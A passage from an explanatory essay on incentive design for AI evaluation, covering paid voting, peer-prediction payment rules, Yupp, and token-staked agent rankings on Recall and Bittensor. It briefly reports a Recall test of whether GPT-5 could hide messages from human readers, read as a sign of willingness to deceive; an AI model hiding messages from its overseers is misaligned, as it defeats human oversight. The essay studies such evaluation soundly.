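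To close the gap, the platform would have to record the model version, harness code, instructions, tools and spending limit, and retest the agent whenever any of them changed. If each retest took 3,000 votes, an agent whose developer updated the harness every week would need about 156,000 votes a year.

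## What payment does to the quality of votes

If volunteers don't cast enough votes, a platform can pay for more. How careful those votes are then depends on what exactly earns the money:

| Payment rule | What earns money | Easiest way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Per vote | casting a vote | click quickly and often |
| For agreement | choosing the same output as another rater | guess what others will choose |
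| For matching a known answer | being right on comparisons that the platform can check | copy the answer from an AI model |
| Peer prediction | agreeing with others more than chance would explain | follow a cue that other raters also see |

Payment per vote can take forms other than cash. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Google Local Guides, which collected reviews of places. After 200 contributions, a reviewer received extra online storage worth $9.99 a month, regardless of how useful the reviews were.

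### Why paying for agreement rewards not looking

Suppose a platform shows two booking sites to two raters and pays each of them $1 if they choose the same site. Both raters test the sites, and each picks the better one 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Two other raters always vote for the left-hand site without opening either one. They agree every time, so they earn $1 per vote, while the careful pair averages 68 cents.

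A careful rater can't change this alone. If everyone else clicks left and the better site is on either side equally often, a careful rater agrees with the others only half the time and earns 50 cents on average. Economists call a pattern of behaviour an *equilibrium* if nobody can gain by departing from it alone. This one is an *uninformative equilibrium*, because the votes contain no information about the sites.

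Some proposals for evaluating AI use reputation instead of money to reward reviewers for agreeing with each other. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes a platform that would score reviewers by how closely their ratings follow the consensus. High scorers would get priority in reviewing new tests, and the platform could remove reviewers whose scores stayed low. A reviewer who kept finding errors that everyone else had missed, such as an agent's double bookings, would get a low score.

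### Subtracting agreement across different tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh published a correction in 2013, which Shnayder and colleagues later extended to questions with more than two answers. Each rater judges several pairs of sites. The platform pays a rater for agreeing with a peer on a pair that both have judged. It deducts the same amount if the rater's choice on a second pair matches the peer's choice on a third. Expected pay is therefore

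P(same choice on the same task) − P(same choice on different tasks).

Raters who always click left agree just as often on different tasks as on the same one, so they earn nothing. The table assumes that the better site is on the left half the time:

| What the raters do | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on different tasks | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test the sites and are right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
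| Both always click left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both vote at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both choose the agent with the longer report | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, raters who look only at the length of the agents' reports earn almost three times as much as honest ones. The longer report is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so their votes vary from task to task just as real judgements do. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that if raters can see an easily checked cue such as length or formatting, no rule based only on their votes can guarantee that honest work pays best, unless the platform already knows how honest answers are distributed.

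The correction also works only if careful raters tend to agree with their peers. Suppose the worse site has a prettier calendar and a hidden fault, so that most raters are right only 25% of the time. They agree with each other 62.5% of the time and earn 0.625 − 0.50 = 0.125 each. A rater who finds the fault and votes for the better site agrees with them only 25% of the time, so the platform fines that rater 0.25 (0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25).

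Balance between left and right also matters, but it is easier to arrange. If the better site were on the left in 90% of tasks, honest raters would agree fairly often even on different tasks, and their pay would fall from 0.18 to about 0.065. Shuffling the sides prevents this, but the platform can't do much about raters who have another reason to vote, such as a bribe or a bet on the leaderboard.

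Comparisons between AI systems also break the assumption that all tasks are alike. If people prefer agent A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C, so their answers are linked. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on these links. If a rater is right to prefer A to B, a third agent C should beat B more often than it beats A. The rater therefore gets a bonus if a second person prefers C to B, and pays a penalty if another prefers C to A. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on data about people's tastes in sushi and music, and found that raters had a stronger incentive to answer honestly than falsely, even though the data didn't fit the theory perfectly. But the proof assumes that each rater has only one piece of information about a pair. If everyone voted for the longer report, they would again earn nearly three times as much as honest raters who are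 right 80% of the time.

### Two earlier forms of peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a method in 2005 that treats each vote as a forecast of another person's vote. The platform has to know beforehand how votes are related. In the example above, it knows that a rater who prefers the left-hand site has a 68% chance of meeting a peer who does too. When the rater votes left, the platform enters a forecast of 68% for left and pays the rater for its accuracy, for example by paying 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecast gave to the peer's actual vote. A rater whose peer is honest earns 0.78 on average by voting honestly and 0.65 by voting the opposite way. But two raters who always click left earn 0.90 each, so the uninformative equilibrium pays best.

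The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the platform to know how votes are related. Each rater chooses a site and predicts what share of the others will choose it. Raters earn money for accurate predictions and for choosing a site that turns out to be more popular than people predicted. If 70% choose A and the average prediction was 60%, A's supporters earn ln(0.70/0.60) = 0.15, while B's supporters get ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29. People who like A tend to take their own taste as a sign that A is popular, so they expect others to underestimate it, and voting honestly gives them the highest expected payment. In the uninformative equilibrium, everyone chooses the left site and predicts that everyone else will too, so all predictions are perfect and nobody gains by opening the sites. Prelec's guarantee also strictly requires an infinite number of raters, as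 Gao and colleagues point out, and Shnayder and colleagues add that people are bad at estimating probabilities.

Gao and colleagues cite three experiments with these methods in which participants answered truthfully and one in which they settled on an uninformative equilibrium.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models. A model's answer scores well if it helps a judge predict the other models' answers. No human has to know the correct answer, but models that share a mistake could also score well, because each one's wrong answer would help the judge predict the others'.

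### Checking raters against known answers

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler rule. The platform checks a random share of judgements against a trusted evaluator's, pays for matches, and pays a flat amount for everything else. Each rater's income doesn't depend on what other raters do, so there is no lazy equilibrium. Gao and colleagues proved that this rule takes fewer trusted evaluations than the peer-prediction methods they compared it with. They had also used such a system for peer grading in a large class for three years, and reported that it worked well.

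For booking sites, the platform could build pairs in which one site double-books and mix them in with ordinary comparisons. Suppose a proper test takes a rater two minutes, worth 40 cents, and raises the chance of choosing the sound site from 50% to 80%. If one comparison in ten is a check, the bonus for getting it right must be at least

$0.40 / (0.1 × 0.3) = $13.33.

A careful rater earns that bonus on 8% of comparisons, so the average cost is $1.07 per vote. Retesting one agent every week takes 156,000 votes a year, which would cost about $166,000 at that price. The checks also work only for faults that someone has thought to plant, and they can't cover matters of taste.

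*Users as Annotators* (2025) offers a cheaper way to check volunteers' votes. The method presents users with answers from two models, one known to be better overall, and gives less weight to users who often prefer the weaker model. If attentive users choose the stronger model 80% of the time, they will choose it in 16 of 20 comparisons on average. Someone clicking at random would choose it 16 or more times in fewer than 1% of cases. The method also gives less weight to users whose tastes are sincere but unusual.

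AI assistants weaken raters' incentive to check answers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies raters who receive an AI model's answer and can either check it or submit it unchanged. Suppose checking takes effort worth 40 cents and always catches a mistake. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a payment of $2 for each correct answer is enough to make checking worthwhile, since 0.2 × $2 = $0.40. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the payment has to be $20. Yin and colleagues proved that if payment depends only on accuracy, the necessary amount grows without limit as the AI improves. Their proof also covers some rules that pay for agreement with other raters.

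Their solution is to plant mistakes. If the platform gives the rater a wrong AI answer in one task out of ten and pays $4 for catching it, checking is again worth 0.1 × $4 = $0.40 per task, however good the AI normally is. This works only if raters can't recognise the planted mistakes. It is also harder to do on a public voting site, where raters can paste both outputs into their own chatbot. The platform would have to find comparisons that chatbots get wrong. Otherwise, it could end up paying people to pass on an AI judge's opinion and biases, and publishing the result as a human ranking.

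### Experiments on payment and effort

A small payment can lead to worse performance than no payment. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports experiments in which larger payments produced better results than smaller ones, but some paid groups did worse than an unpaid group. In one experiment, students at the University of Haifa took an IQ test. All received 60 Israeli shekels for taking part, and some also earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer (a shekel was worth about 29 US cents). On average, students offered 1 or 3 shekels did best, and those offered 0.1 did worst, significantly worse than students who earned nothing per answer.

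The median student gave 24 correct answers in the 0.1-shekel group and 37 in the 1-shekel group, a difference of 13, according to Decision Science News. Within the 1-shekel group, the first and third quartiles were also 13 answers apart. By this measure, choosing good raters can matter as much as paying them well.

Higher pay doesn't reliably lead to better work. In two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, workers who were paid more did more work, but not better work. They also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers who were paid less.

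Bonuses for quality have a better record. In randomised experiments on the same market, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, 2015) found that such bonuses improved the work on some tasks but not all.

Another experiment compared many incentive schemes for crowd workers. The social and psychological schemes had no measurable effect. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers with no special incentive gave 2.08 correct answers on average. The two best schemes, the Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers, each raised that average by almost half a correct answer.

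A penalty for disagreement can work even though it in effect pays raters to agree, because always clicking left pays only if a rater expects others to do the same. Strangers in a short experiment have little chance to find a common shortcut, and the correct answer may be the easiest one to agree on. Regular users of a paid voting platform have months to find a shortcut, and they can publish advice for each other.

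### Yupp

Yupp tried paid voting on a large scale. Pankaj Gupta and Gilad Mishne launched it in June 2025 with $33 million from investors led by the cryptocurrency arm of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Users typed a request, saw answers from at least two of more than 500 AI models, chose the best answer and said why. Yupp gave them credits in return, ranked the models on a public leaderboard and sold the data to AI developers.

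Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* reports that users who gave feedback opened a digital scratch card, which usually held between 0 and 250 credits. A thousand credits were worth $1, and users could withdraw up to $50 a month. An ordinary request cost 50 credits, according to Bankless' *Yupp*. If the cards averaged 125 credits, a comparison earned a user a net 75 credits, or 7.5 cents. That is far below the $1.07 per careful vote in the example above, although users also got an answer to their request.

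Some users could earn much more by recruiting new users than by doing comparisons. PaidFromSurveys' *Yupp.ai Review* reports a reward of 5,000 credits for each new user who tried the service, about what the recruiter would earn from 67 comparisons.

Yupp promised more credits for better feedback, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Users could hardly tell what counted as better. The Tom's Guide reviewer found the amounts almost random, but noticed that ticking more feedback options earned more credits. Extra ticks may add little information. In a separate study by Prolific, which recruits research participants, a single overall impression accounted for 65% of the variation in people's five ratings of a pair of models.

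Some users treated the work as a source of income from the start. *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025), an anonymous guide dated the day after the launch, recommends 10 to 20 comparisons a day and regular small withdrawals. It tells readers to give thoughtful feedback, but also to choose a winner every time and to refer friends or "well-maintained secondary accounts". The guide is evidence only of what one user thought Yupp rewarded. But a user who followed it would pick a winner even when two answers were equally good, and the ranking would count that arbitrary choice as a preference.

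No published study seems to have measured how carefully Yupp's users voted. Yupp recorded their choices on a blockchain, but that doesn't show whether they read both answers. Several AI labs paid for the data, so the labs presumably found some value in it.

Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026, when it had over 1.3 million users. Gupta said the product hadn't gained enough traction and the market had changed, according to a news report reposted by Infinity Compliance. He expected the future to belong to "agentic systems", or models connected to tools and other software, and thought this made it hard for crowdsourced model evaluation to survive as a business. The company returned its remaining money to investors. Failory's *Paid to use AI* adds, citing TechCrunch, that labs were spending more on feedback from specialists. It also says that most users eventually want one system that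 works instead of several answers to compare.

Gupta's explanation can't be complete, because Arena, which doesn't pay its voters, reached an annual revenue rate of $100 million less than three months later. But by the time Yupp closed, Arena had moved beyond chat answers and was running votes on working websites. Yupp's failure is therefore better evidence about the demand for comparisons of chat answers than about the effect of payment on votes.

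### X's ban on paid posting

Payment caused a clearer problem on the social network X. Two cryptocurrency companies, Kaito and Cookie DAO, ran apps that gave people points and tokens for posting about crypto projects there. The apps were meant to reward people for finding and sharing useful information, an idea supporters called "InfoFi" (information finance), but many users had AI write their posts and replies.

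In January 2026, X banned apps that reward users for posting and cut off their access to its data. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed them for "a tremendous amount of AI slop" and spam replies, according to Cointelegraph's *Kaito winds down crypto-backed ‘Yaps’ as X bans payments for ‘AI slop’*. Within an hour, Kaito announced it was ending its product, Yaps, and Cookie DAO also closed its version, Snaps. Kaito's token fell by about 18% and Cookie DAO's by about 16%.

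BitPinas' *X Bans InfoFi Apps That Paid Users to Post, Citing Spam Surge* reports the reply of Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, who said that Kaito had filtered participants, for example by checking their blockchain accounts, and that other projects with weaker filters had attracted the spam. It also reports Cookie DAO's statement that it had always believed it was following X's rules. Hu had an interest in blaming competitors, and Bier's announcement gave no figures for the spam. Even so, Bier and Hu agreed that payment had produced low-quality posts, although they disagreed about whose payments were responsible.

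Payment per vote creates the same incentive, and careless votes may be harder to spot than automated replies, because a reader can often recognise an automated reply from its text, while a careless vote is a single click that looks like any other. But a voting platform has more reason to filter out careless votes, because they damage its own ranking, whereas the posts InfoFi companies paid for cluttered someone else's network.

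### Free access as a reward

Arena doesn't pay its voters, but it lets them use expensive models for free, and an agent that builds a whole website can be worth far more to them than a few cents per vote. They already have their answer when they vote, so they can click on anything. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) point out in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that free access attracts users but gives them no particular reason to vote carefully.

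However, Arena's users can leave without voting, as they do after most conversations. Many of those who don't vote may have no clear preference, and a platform that pays per vote would give them a reason to pick something anyway. The repair shop owner also has her own reason to compare the two booking sites she gets, because she needs one.

To see how much careless votes matter, Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one didn't move. They had no way to estimate how many of Arena's real votes are careless.

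Random votes mainly add noise. If 10% of votes are random, a model that would win 64% of its comparisons wins 62.6%, and its lead shrinks from 100 rating points to about 90. Every lead shrinks in a similar way, so the expected order stays the same. The two models probably moved so far because they had few votes and other models had similar ratings. Collecting more votes would largely solve that, but it would not help if raters had all learned to choose the longer report.

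Free access also determines who votes. The French government's public arena offers a choice of models in the same way and has published a leaderboard since November 2025. *compar:IA* (2026) describes its rankings as indicative, partly because people choose whether to vote.

An alternative is to recruit paid participants from the general population, as Prolific has done for its own leaderboard. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes by 23,707 people in the UK and US up to June 2026. The more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering 2.5 times as often as a less effective answer won with the help of length or flattery. Longer answers had no advantage, whereas length had by far the largest effect of any style feature in Arena's votes in 2024. Flattery helped a little. When two models were otherwise equally strong, an answer more flattering than its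 rival by one standard deviation won about 53% of the time.

These results suggest that paid voters can judge well, but they don't show that payment is the reason. Prolific's voters, models and period all differ from those in the Arena data, and AI models scored how effective and flattering the answers were. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to paid participants. A fairer test would pay a random half of the voters on one platform and compare how often each half misses a planted fault.

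## Ranking agents by staked tokens

A paid voter who clicks carelessly usually loses nothing but a bonus. Someone who stakes tokens on an agent puts up their own money and may lose it. The case for trusting a ranking built from stakes has four premises:

1. People who know more stake more.
2. Wrong judgements lose money.
3. Something other than the stakes decides who loses.
4. Cheating costs more than it gains.

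Whether they hold depends on how a project pays its stakers. There are three main designs:

| Design | What token holders do | What decides who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Token-curated registry | vote entries in or out of a list | the votes of other holders |
| Curation market | buy tokens tied to one agent | whether others buy later |
| Outcome-settled stake | lock tokens behind an agent | a measured result |

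### Voting entries in or out

In a token-curated registry, the holders of a token keep a list, for example of reliable agents for building websites. To list an agent, a developer puts down a deposit. Anyone who thinks the agent is bad can match the deposit and force a vote, in which each token counts as one vote. The winner of the dispute and the holders who voted with the majority share the loser's deposit. The software developer Mike Goldin published the best-known version in 2017.

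Suppose both deposits are 100 tokens, and the challenger has found that the agent's booking sites accept two customers for the same slot. Holders of 600 tokens vote to keep the agent because they like how the sites look, while holders of 400 vote to remove it. The challenger loses 100 tokens despite being right. If the majority splits half of them in proportion to the tokens they voted with, a holder who voted with 30 tokens receives 50 × 30/600 = 2.5. This kind of registry rewards voters for agreeing with each other, so it has the same weakness as paying two raters to choose the same site.

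Supporters reply that holders want an accurate list because a list people trust makes the token more valuable. But whoever checks an agent bears the whole cost and gets only a share of the benefit. If a proper check takes an hour of work worth $20 and adds $500 to the combined value of all tokens, only someone who owns at least 4% of them recovers the cost.

### Early backers and later buyers

In a curation market, each agent has its own token, and a program sells it at a price that rises with the number sold. Suppose the price in dollars equals the number of tokens outstanding. Buying enough tokens to raise the supply from *a* to *b* then costs

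(b² − a²)/2.

An early backer pays (10² − 0²)/2 = $50 for the first ten tokens. If other people's purchases then raise the supply to 30, the backer can sell those ten for (30² − 20²)/2 = $250, regardless of the agent's quality.

The profit of $200 comes from the later buyers. They paid (30² − 10²)/2 = $400 for their 20 tokens, and the program now holds only $200 to buy them back. Someone who finds an excellent agent that nobody else notices gets only the original $50 back. Buyers profit by predicting what others will buy, and an agent's quality affects that profit only if the other buyers care about it.

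John Maynard Keynes described the same problem in 1936. He compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the reader whose choices come closest to the average wins. A reader who wants to win ignores their own taste and guesses what the others will choose. Since the others do the same, the result may not reflect anyone's opinion of the faces.

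The token price rewards people for looking for good agents early, which is useful if later buyers test the agents for themselves. It would also help if an agent's customers paid fees to token holders, who could then earn money from a good agent without selling their tokens, much as shareholders earn dividends. Without such income, the price depends on what buyers expect others to pay. Everyone can also see the price, which encourages the herding that Salganik and colleagues found among people who could see download counts.

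### Stakes settled by a result

The contest to build a booking site by Friday used outcome-settled stakes. Onlookers staked 400, 250, 200, 100 and 50 tokens on the five agents, and the winner's backers shared the pool. People who backed the other agents lost their stakes, and the amounts staked didn't determine which agent won.

It's less certain that people who know more will stake more. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing repeated bets, recommends staking the fraction

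p − (1 − p)/b

of one's money, where *p* is the chance of winning and *b* is the profit per token staked. Suppose a bet pays four times the stake, so *b* is 3. An expert who rightly sees a 40% chance should stake 0.4 − 0.6/3 = 20% of her tokens. If she owns 100, she stakes 20. A rich amateur with 1,000 tokens who wrongly sees the same chance in another agent stakes 200, and so has ten times her influence.

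Losses correct this over time. If the amateur's picks win only 25% of the time, his tokens typically shrink by about 5% per contest, while hers grow by about 5.5%. After 23 contests she has more than he does, and after 50 she typically has about 1,500 tokens and he has 83. The correction is slow, and it disappears if wrong picks lose nothing or if he keeps buying more tokens.

The cost of cheating can also be calculated. On Thursday, the developer of the last-placed agent could add 400 tokens to the 50 already on it and take first place. If the agent has a 5% chance of winning, the developer gets back 0.05 × 1,400 × 400/450 = 62 tokens on average, a loss of 338. The extra tokens also raise the payout on the second agent from 4 to 5.6 times the stake, which gives well-informed people more reason to correct the ranking. The developer profits only if a day in first place brings in business worth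 more than 338 tokens, or if the developer can also influence Friday's result, as someone who bets on Arena's ranking might try to do.

### How people back agents on Recall

Recall shows how far a working system can depart from this model. In 2025 and early 2026, its documentation described the following process:

1. A competition tests agents on one skill. Programs score trading and coding, while people or AI models judge writing.
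2. Users lock up Recall's token, RECALL. According to Recall's *Staking & boosting*, each staked token gives one unit of "Boost" in every competition.
3. Users assign their Boost to the agents they expect to do well.
4. The agents compete, and Recall records the results on a blockchain.
5. Half of the backers' reward pool goes to those who backed the winner, a quarter to those who backed the runner-up, and so on down to tenth place. Backers of the same agent share in proportion to their Boost.
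6. The results update a public ranking of agents for that skill.

Recall's *Competition rewards* gives an example with a pool of 1,000 tokens. The winner's backers share 500 of them, so someone who supplied 30% of the winner's Boost receives 150.

Recall tells stakers that they "do not spend or lose" the tokens they stake, and those who back a poor agent earn nothing. Yet Recall also calls its rankings "ungameable because real capital is at risk". USV, a venture firm that has invested in Recall, likewise writes that "poor judgment has costs", although under these rules the only cost is a missed reward. Stakers also risk a fall in the token's price while their tokens are locked, but that risk is the same whichever agent they back.

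Without the penalty, people who know nothing have a reason to join on Recall, whereas in the booking contest they had a reason to stay out. Suppose users assign 10,000 Boost in total in a competition with a pool of 1,000 tokens. A user who spreads 100 Boost over the agents in the same proportions as everyone else gets a hundredth of every agent's share, or 10 tokens, whichever agent wins. In the booking contest, the same strategy would only return the stake.

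Recall advises users to assign all of their Boost every time. The same tokens give separate Boost in each competition, so users can't move influence from one skill to another. Because Boost depends on how many tokens a user owns and not on what she knows, a programmer with 100 tokens has 100 Boost for judging coding agents, which she understands, and another 100 for judging traders, which she doesn't.

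Some competitions also halve the value of Boost each day to reward early backers, so by the fourth day it counts for an eighth of its original value. If ten agents are equally backed, a blind guess has a 10% chance of picking the winner. A user who spends three days testing them would have to be right 80% of the time to earn as much as someone who guessed on the first day. The rule discourages people from waiting to copy others, but it also discourages careful testing.

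The sums are too small to justify much testing. CoinMarketCap's *Latest Recall (RECALL) News Update* (2026) mentions a November 2025 competition that offered agents and backers a combined 40,000 tokens in prizes. At the 30 April 2026 price it gives, just under 5 cents per token, the prizes would be worth about $1,900.

The competition result that determines the rewards can be flawed too. In some trading competitions, Recall ranks agents by the Calmar ratio, which is the annualised return divided by the largest fall from a peak. Recall chose this ratio to reward consistency, but it can rank a steadier agent lower. An agent that gains 10% in a week after a 10% dip scores (1.1^(365/7) − 1)/0.10, or about 1,430. An agent that makes the same gain without a dip scores only 100, because Recall sets the ratio at 100 for any agent that makes money without a fall.

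### Stakes in the reputation score

In June 2025, Recall described how competition results and stakes would combine into a reputation score called AgentRank. Each agent starts with a baseline performance score and low certainty. Results move the performance score up or down. Certainty rises with every competition, and also when the stake on the agent grows relative to the stakes on other agents in the same skill. Greater certainty gives a higher AgentRank, which earns the agent more tokens.

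Staking can change the order of agents without changing their estimated skill. *Too Many AIs, Too Little Trust*, an article by Saurabh that Recall sponsored, says stakes only speed up certainty and can't turn poor results into a good score. But suppose two agents have the same estimated skill of 1,500 points, one with a margin of 50 and the other with a margin of 100. If the ranking uses the bottom of each range, the first gets 1,450 and the second 1,400. Backers of the second agent could close the gap just by staking more tokens, which would narrow its margin.

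The June plan was also partly circular, because it promised rewards for backing agents whose AgentRank would improve, and the backers' own stakes would help to improve it. An early backer could therefore gain by persuading others to stake on the same agent, as in a curation market. The later reward rules avoid this by basing rewards on an agent's place in the competition.

Stake-weighting stops users from cheating by opening more accounts. A user who splits 1,000 tokens among ten accounts has the same Boost as before, whereas ten accounts on a voting platform can cast ten times as many votes as one. Saurabh adds that buying enough stake to manipulate the system could cost more than it gains. But a developer who buys tokens to back their own agent keeps them and can sell them after the lock-up period, so the cost is the change in the token's price plus whatever the developer could have earned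 by backing better agents.

### Model Arena and the GPT-5 forecasts

In August 2025 Recall published results from Model Arena, where it compared 50 AI models on eight skills using tests its users had designed. The skills included coding, summarising documents, delivering bad news with empathy, and following an instruction not to use em dashes.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5, Recall also ran a game in which people predicted how it would compare with other models. Recall's *Model Arena* reports that 158,175 people made 7.8 million predictions, of which 65.9% were correct. Recall had not yet issued its token, so the game tested the judgement of a crowd that had staked no tokens.

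Despite the 65.9%, the game offers little evidence that the crowd knew which models were good at which skills. GPT-5 won 65.8% of its matchups, so someone who picked it every time would have been right about as often, if people spread their predictions evenly over the matchups. Recall's *Predicted Model Performance* (2025) includes a snapshot from the day before the release, in which the majority predicted that GPT-5 would beat every other model in every skill.

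The forecasts were badly wrong about how well GPT-5 would hide messages from human readers. People predicted that it would score higher than its rival in 72% of matchups, but it did in only 24.4%. Recall points out that the 28.8% of users who went against the consensus were right in 76.6% of those predictions, and asks whether they were lucky or understood something. Anyone who had always picked GPT-5's opponent would have been right 75.6% of the time, so the minority showed hardly any skill beyond choosing that side.

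Recall also highlights that 35.3% of participants got every prediction right in at least one skill. On average, each person made about 49 predictions, or six per skill. If each prediction had a 65.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, about half of the participants would have a perfect record in at least one skill by chance.

The hidden-message test measured whether a model could hide a message when told to. Recall took GPT-5's low score as a sign that it was less willing to deceive, but GPT-5 may just have been bad at the task. If people had staked money on which model was more deceptive, the payouts would have depended on a test that didn't clearly measure deception.

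### What Recall has built and what it has promised

Most published accounts of Recall come from people with an interest in its success. USV and CoinFund, both investors, cite participation, which CoinFund puts at more than 2.1 million forecasts in nine trading contests. This is evidence that many people took part, but not that they could spot good agents. To test whether they could, Recall would have to compare the Boost on each agent at the start of a contest with the final results, and check whether the favourites did better than agents picked by a simple rule, such as backing the previous winner.

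| Part of the design | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Competitions between agents | in operation since 2025 | results over short periods, in which luck matters |
| Rewards for backing winners | introduced in 2025 | participation figures |
| Penalties for backing losers | promised in June 2025, absent from the reward rules | none |
| Markets that any user can open | still planned in October 2025 | none |
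| Positions against an agent | planned as a third phase | none |
| Crowd forecasts without stakes | one large game in 2025 | about as accurate as always picking GPT-5 |

The plan for open markets comes from *The Market Decides Which AI Wins in the Recall Skill Market* (Eren, 2025), an admiring account by a crypto research firm. Saurabh describes the plan for positions against an agent. These would let someone who discovers that a popular agent double-books profit directly from that knowledge. At present, they can only spread their Boost over its rivals.

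Staking seems to have become less important to Recall during 2026. According to CoinMarketCap's AI-written summary, Recall removed Boost from its app's navigation in December 2025 because users found it confusing. The documentation still explained Boost in April 2026, but Recall's *What is In the Arena?* describes the company as a builder of live tests and the publisher of a weekly newsletter on AI performance, and doesn't mention staking. Around May 2026, Recall's publicly listed software projects were mostly tools for coding agents and prediction markets. It is unclear whether users could still back agents with tokens at the end of the year.

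### Bittensor's consensus rule

Bittensor is a much larger network, with a token called TAO. It consists of separate markets, or *subnets*, each for one kind of AI work. *Miners* do the work, and *validators* score it. Other TAO holders can lend their stake to a validator in return for a share of its income. Until early 2025, 41% of new tokens went to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's creator.

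Validators often disagree, so Bittensor combines their scores by stake. In *Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value* (2026), the threshold for this rule is half of the stake. The consensus is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. Suppose three validators score one miner's agent:

| Validator's share of stake | Score for the agent | Stake behind that score or a higher one |
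|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 100% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 10% |

The consensus is 0.2. Bittensor lowers the two higher scores to that level, so the largest holder alone decides the result. A stake-weighted average would have been 0.36.

The rule makes sense when no one has a majority. If the three validators held 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake, the consensus would be 0.5, the middle score. A validator with 10% can't lift a friend's agent by giving it a perfect score, as it could if the scores were averaged.

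However, validators earn more when their scores are close to the consensus. If the agent deserves 0.9 and only the smallest validator has tested it properly, that validator earns less per token than one that gave 0.2. Nothing outside the network establishes who was right, so who loses money depends on how much stake is behind each score.

### Who holds the stake and who gets the rewards

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined 6.7 million daily wallet records from all 64 active subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, which may have made them keener to find faults, but the records are public.

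In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority.

Despite these figures, a majority would typically take several validators, rather than one holder as in the example. Lui and Sun also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all holders' shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same concentration. Among validators, the median subnet had an index of 0.06, equivalent to about 17 equal validators. The most concentrated subnet had an index of 0.47, so its largest validator held at least 47%. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. One owner can control several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher.

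Lui and Sun then compared stake, performance and reward:

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

The strong link between stake and reward among validators is partly intended, since Bittensor pays them for what they stake. The miners' results are more worrying, because a correlation of 0.30 means that performance accounts for only 9% of the variation in their rewards. Stake predicted miners' rewards much better, although it did not indicate how well they performed. Some of the link between miners' stake and rewards may exist because miners who earn more tokens have more to stake.

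Even the measure of performance depends on agreement among validators. A miner's score reflects how much validators trust its work, and a validator's score reflects how closely it follows the other validators, so Lui and Sun couldn't test whether rewards follow quality as a customer would judge it.

One study of Bittensor proposes paying more for performance and ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets. In the study's data, the cap increased the number of wallets needed for a majority. But a large holder could get around it by splitting the stake among many wallets. The data also end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the figures may no longer describe the network.

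### Validators who copy

A validator that earns money by matching the consensus has little reason to test anything, because it can calculate the consensus from published scores and submit that. Bittensor acknowledges in its documentation that validators who did this earned more per staked token than honest ones, who sometimes disagree with the rest. Copying a single trusted validator is easier but pays less than copying the consensus, according to Bittensor's *Weight Copying*.

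New validators have a further motive to copy, because they need good returns to attract stake from other holders and copying provides those returns immediately, as Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains. Each copier adds weight to scores it hasn't checked. If one validator with 10% of the stake tests an agent and six others with 10% each copy the score, validators with 70% of the stake appear to agree, but only one of them has tested the agent.

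Bittensor's main remedy is *commit-reveal*. Validators submit concealed scores and reveal them after a delay, so copiers have to work from old scores. The network's documentation is inconsistent about whether this makes copying impossible or only reduces the reward. The weaker claim is more plausible, because if an agent's score moves from 0.20 to 0.21 during the delay, a copier who submits 0.20 loses almost nothing. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Bittensor's developer Opentensor, likewise argues that the method makes copying unattractive "under appropriate conditions".

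TrustedStake, a company that manages stakes on Bittensor, claims that copiers and honest validators now earn nearly the same returns, according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. Even if that is true, copying is still more profitable because copiers don't pay for testing. For example, if both kinds of validator earn $5,000 a month and testing costs $1,000, the honest validator keeps $4,000 while the copier keeps all $5,000. To make testing worthwhile, the network would have to pay honest validators at least $1,000 a month more than copiers.

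Concealing scores also doesn't help if validators share a shortcut, such as scoring agents by the length of their reports.

### Numerai's stakes on market results

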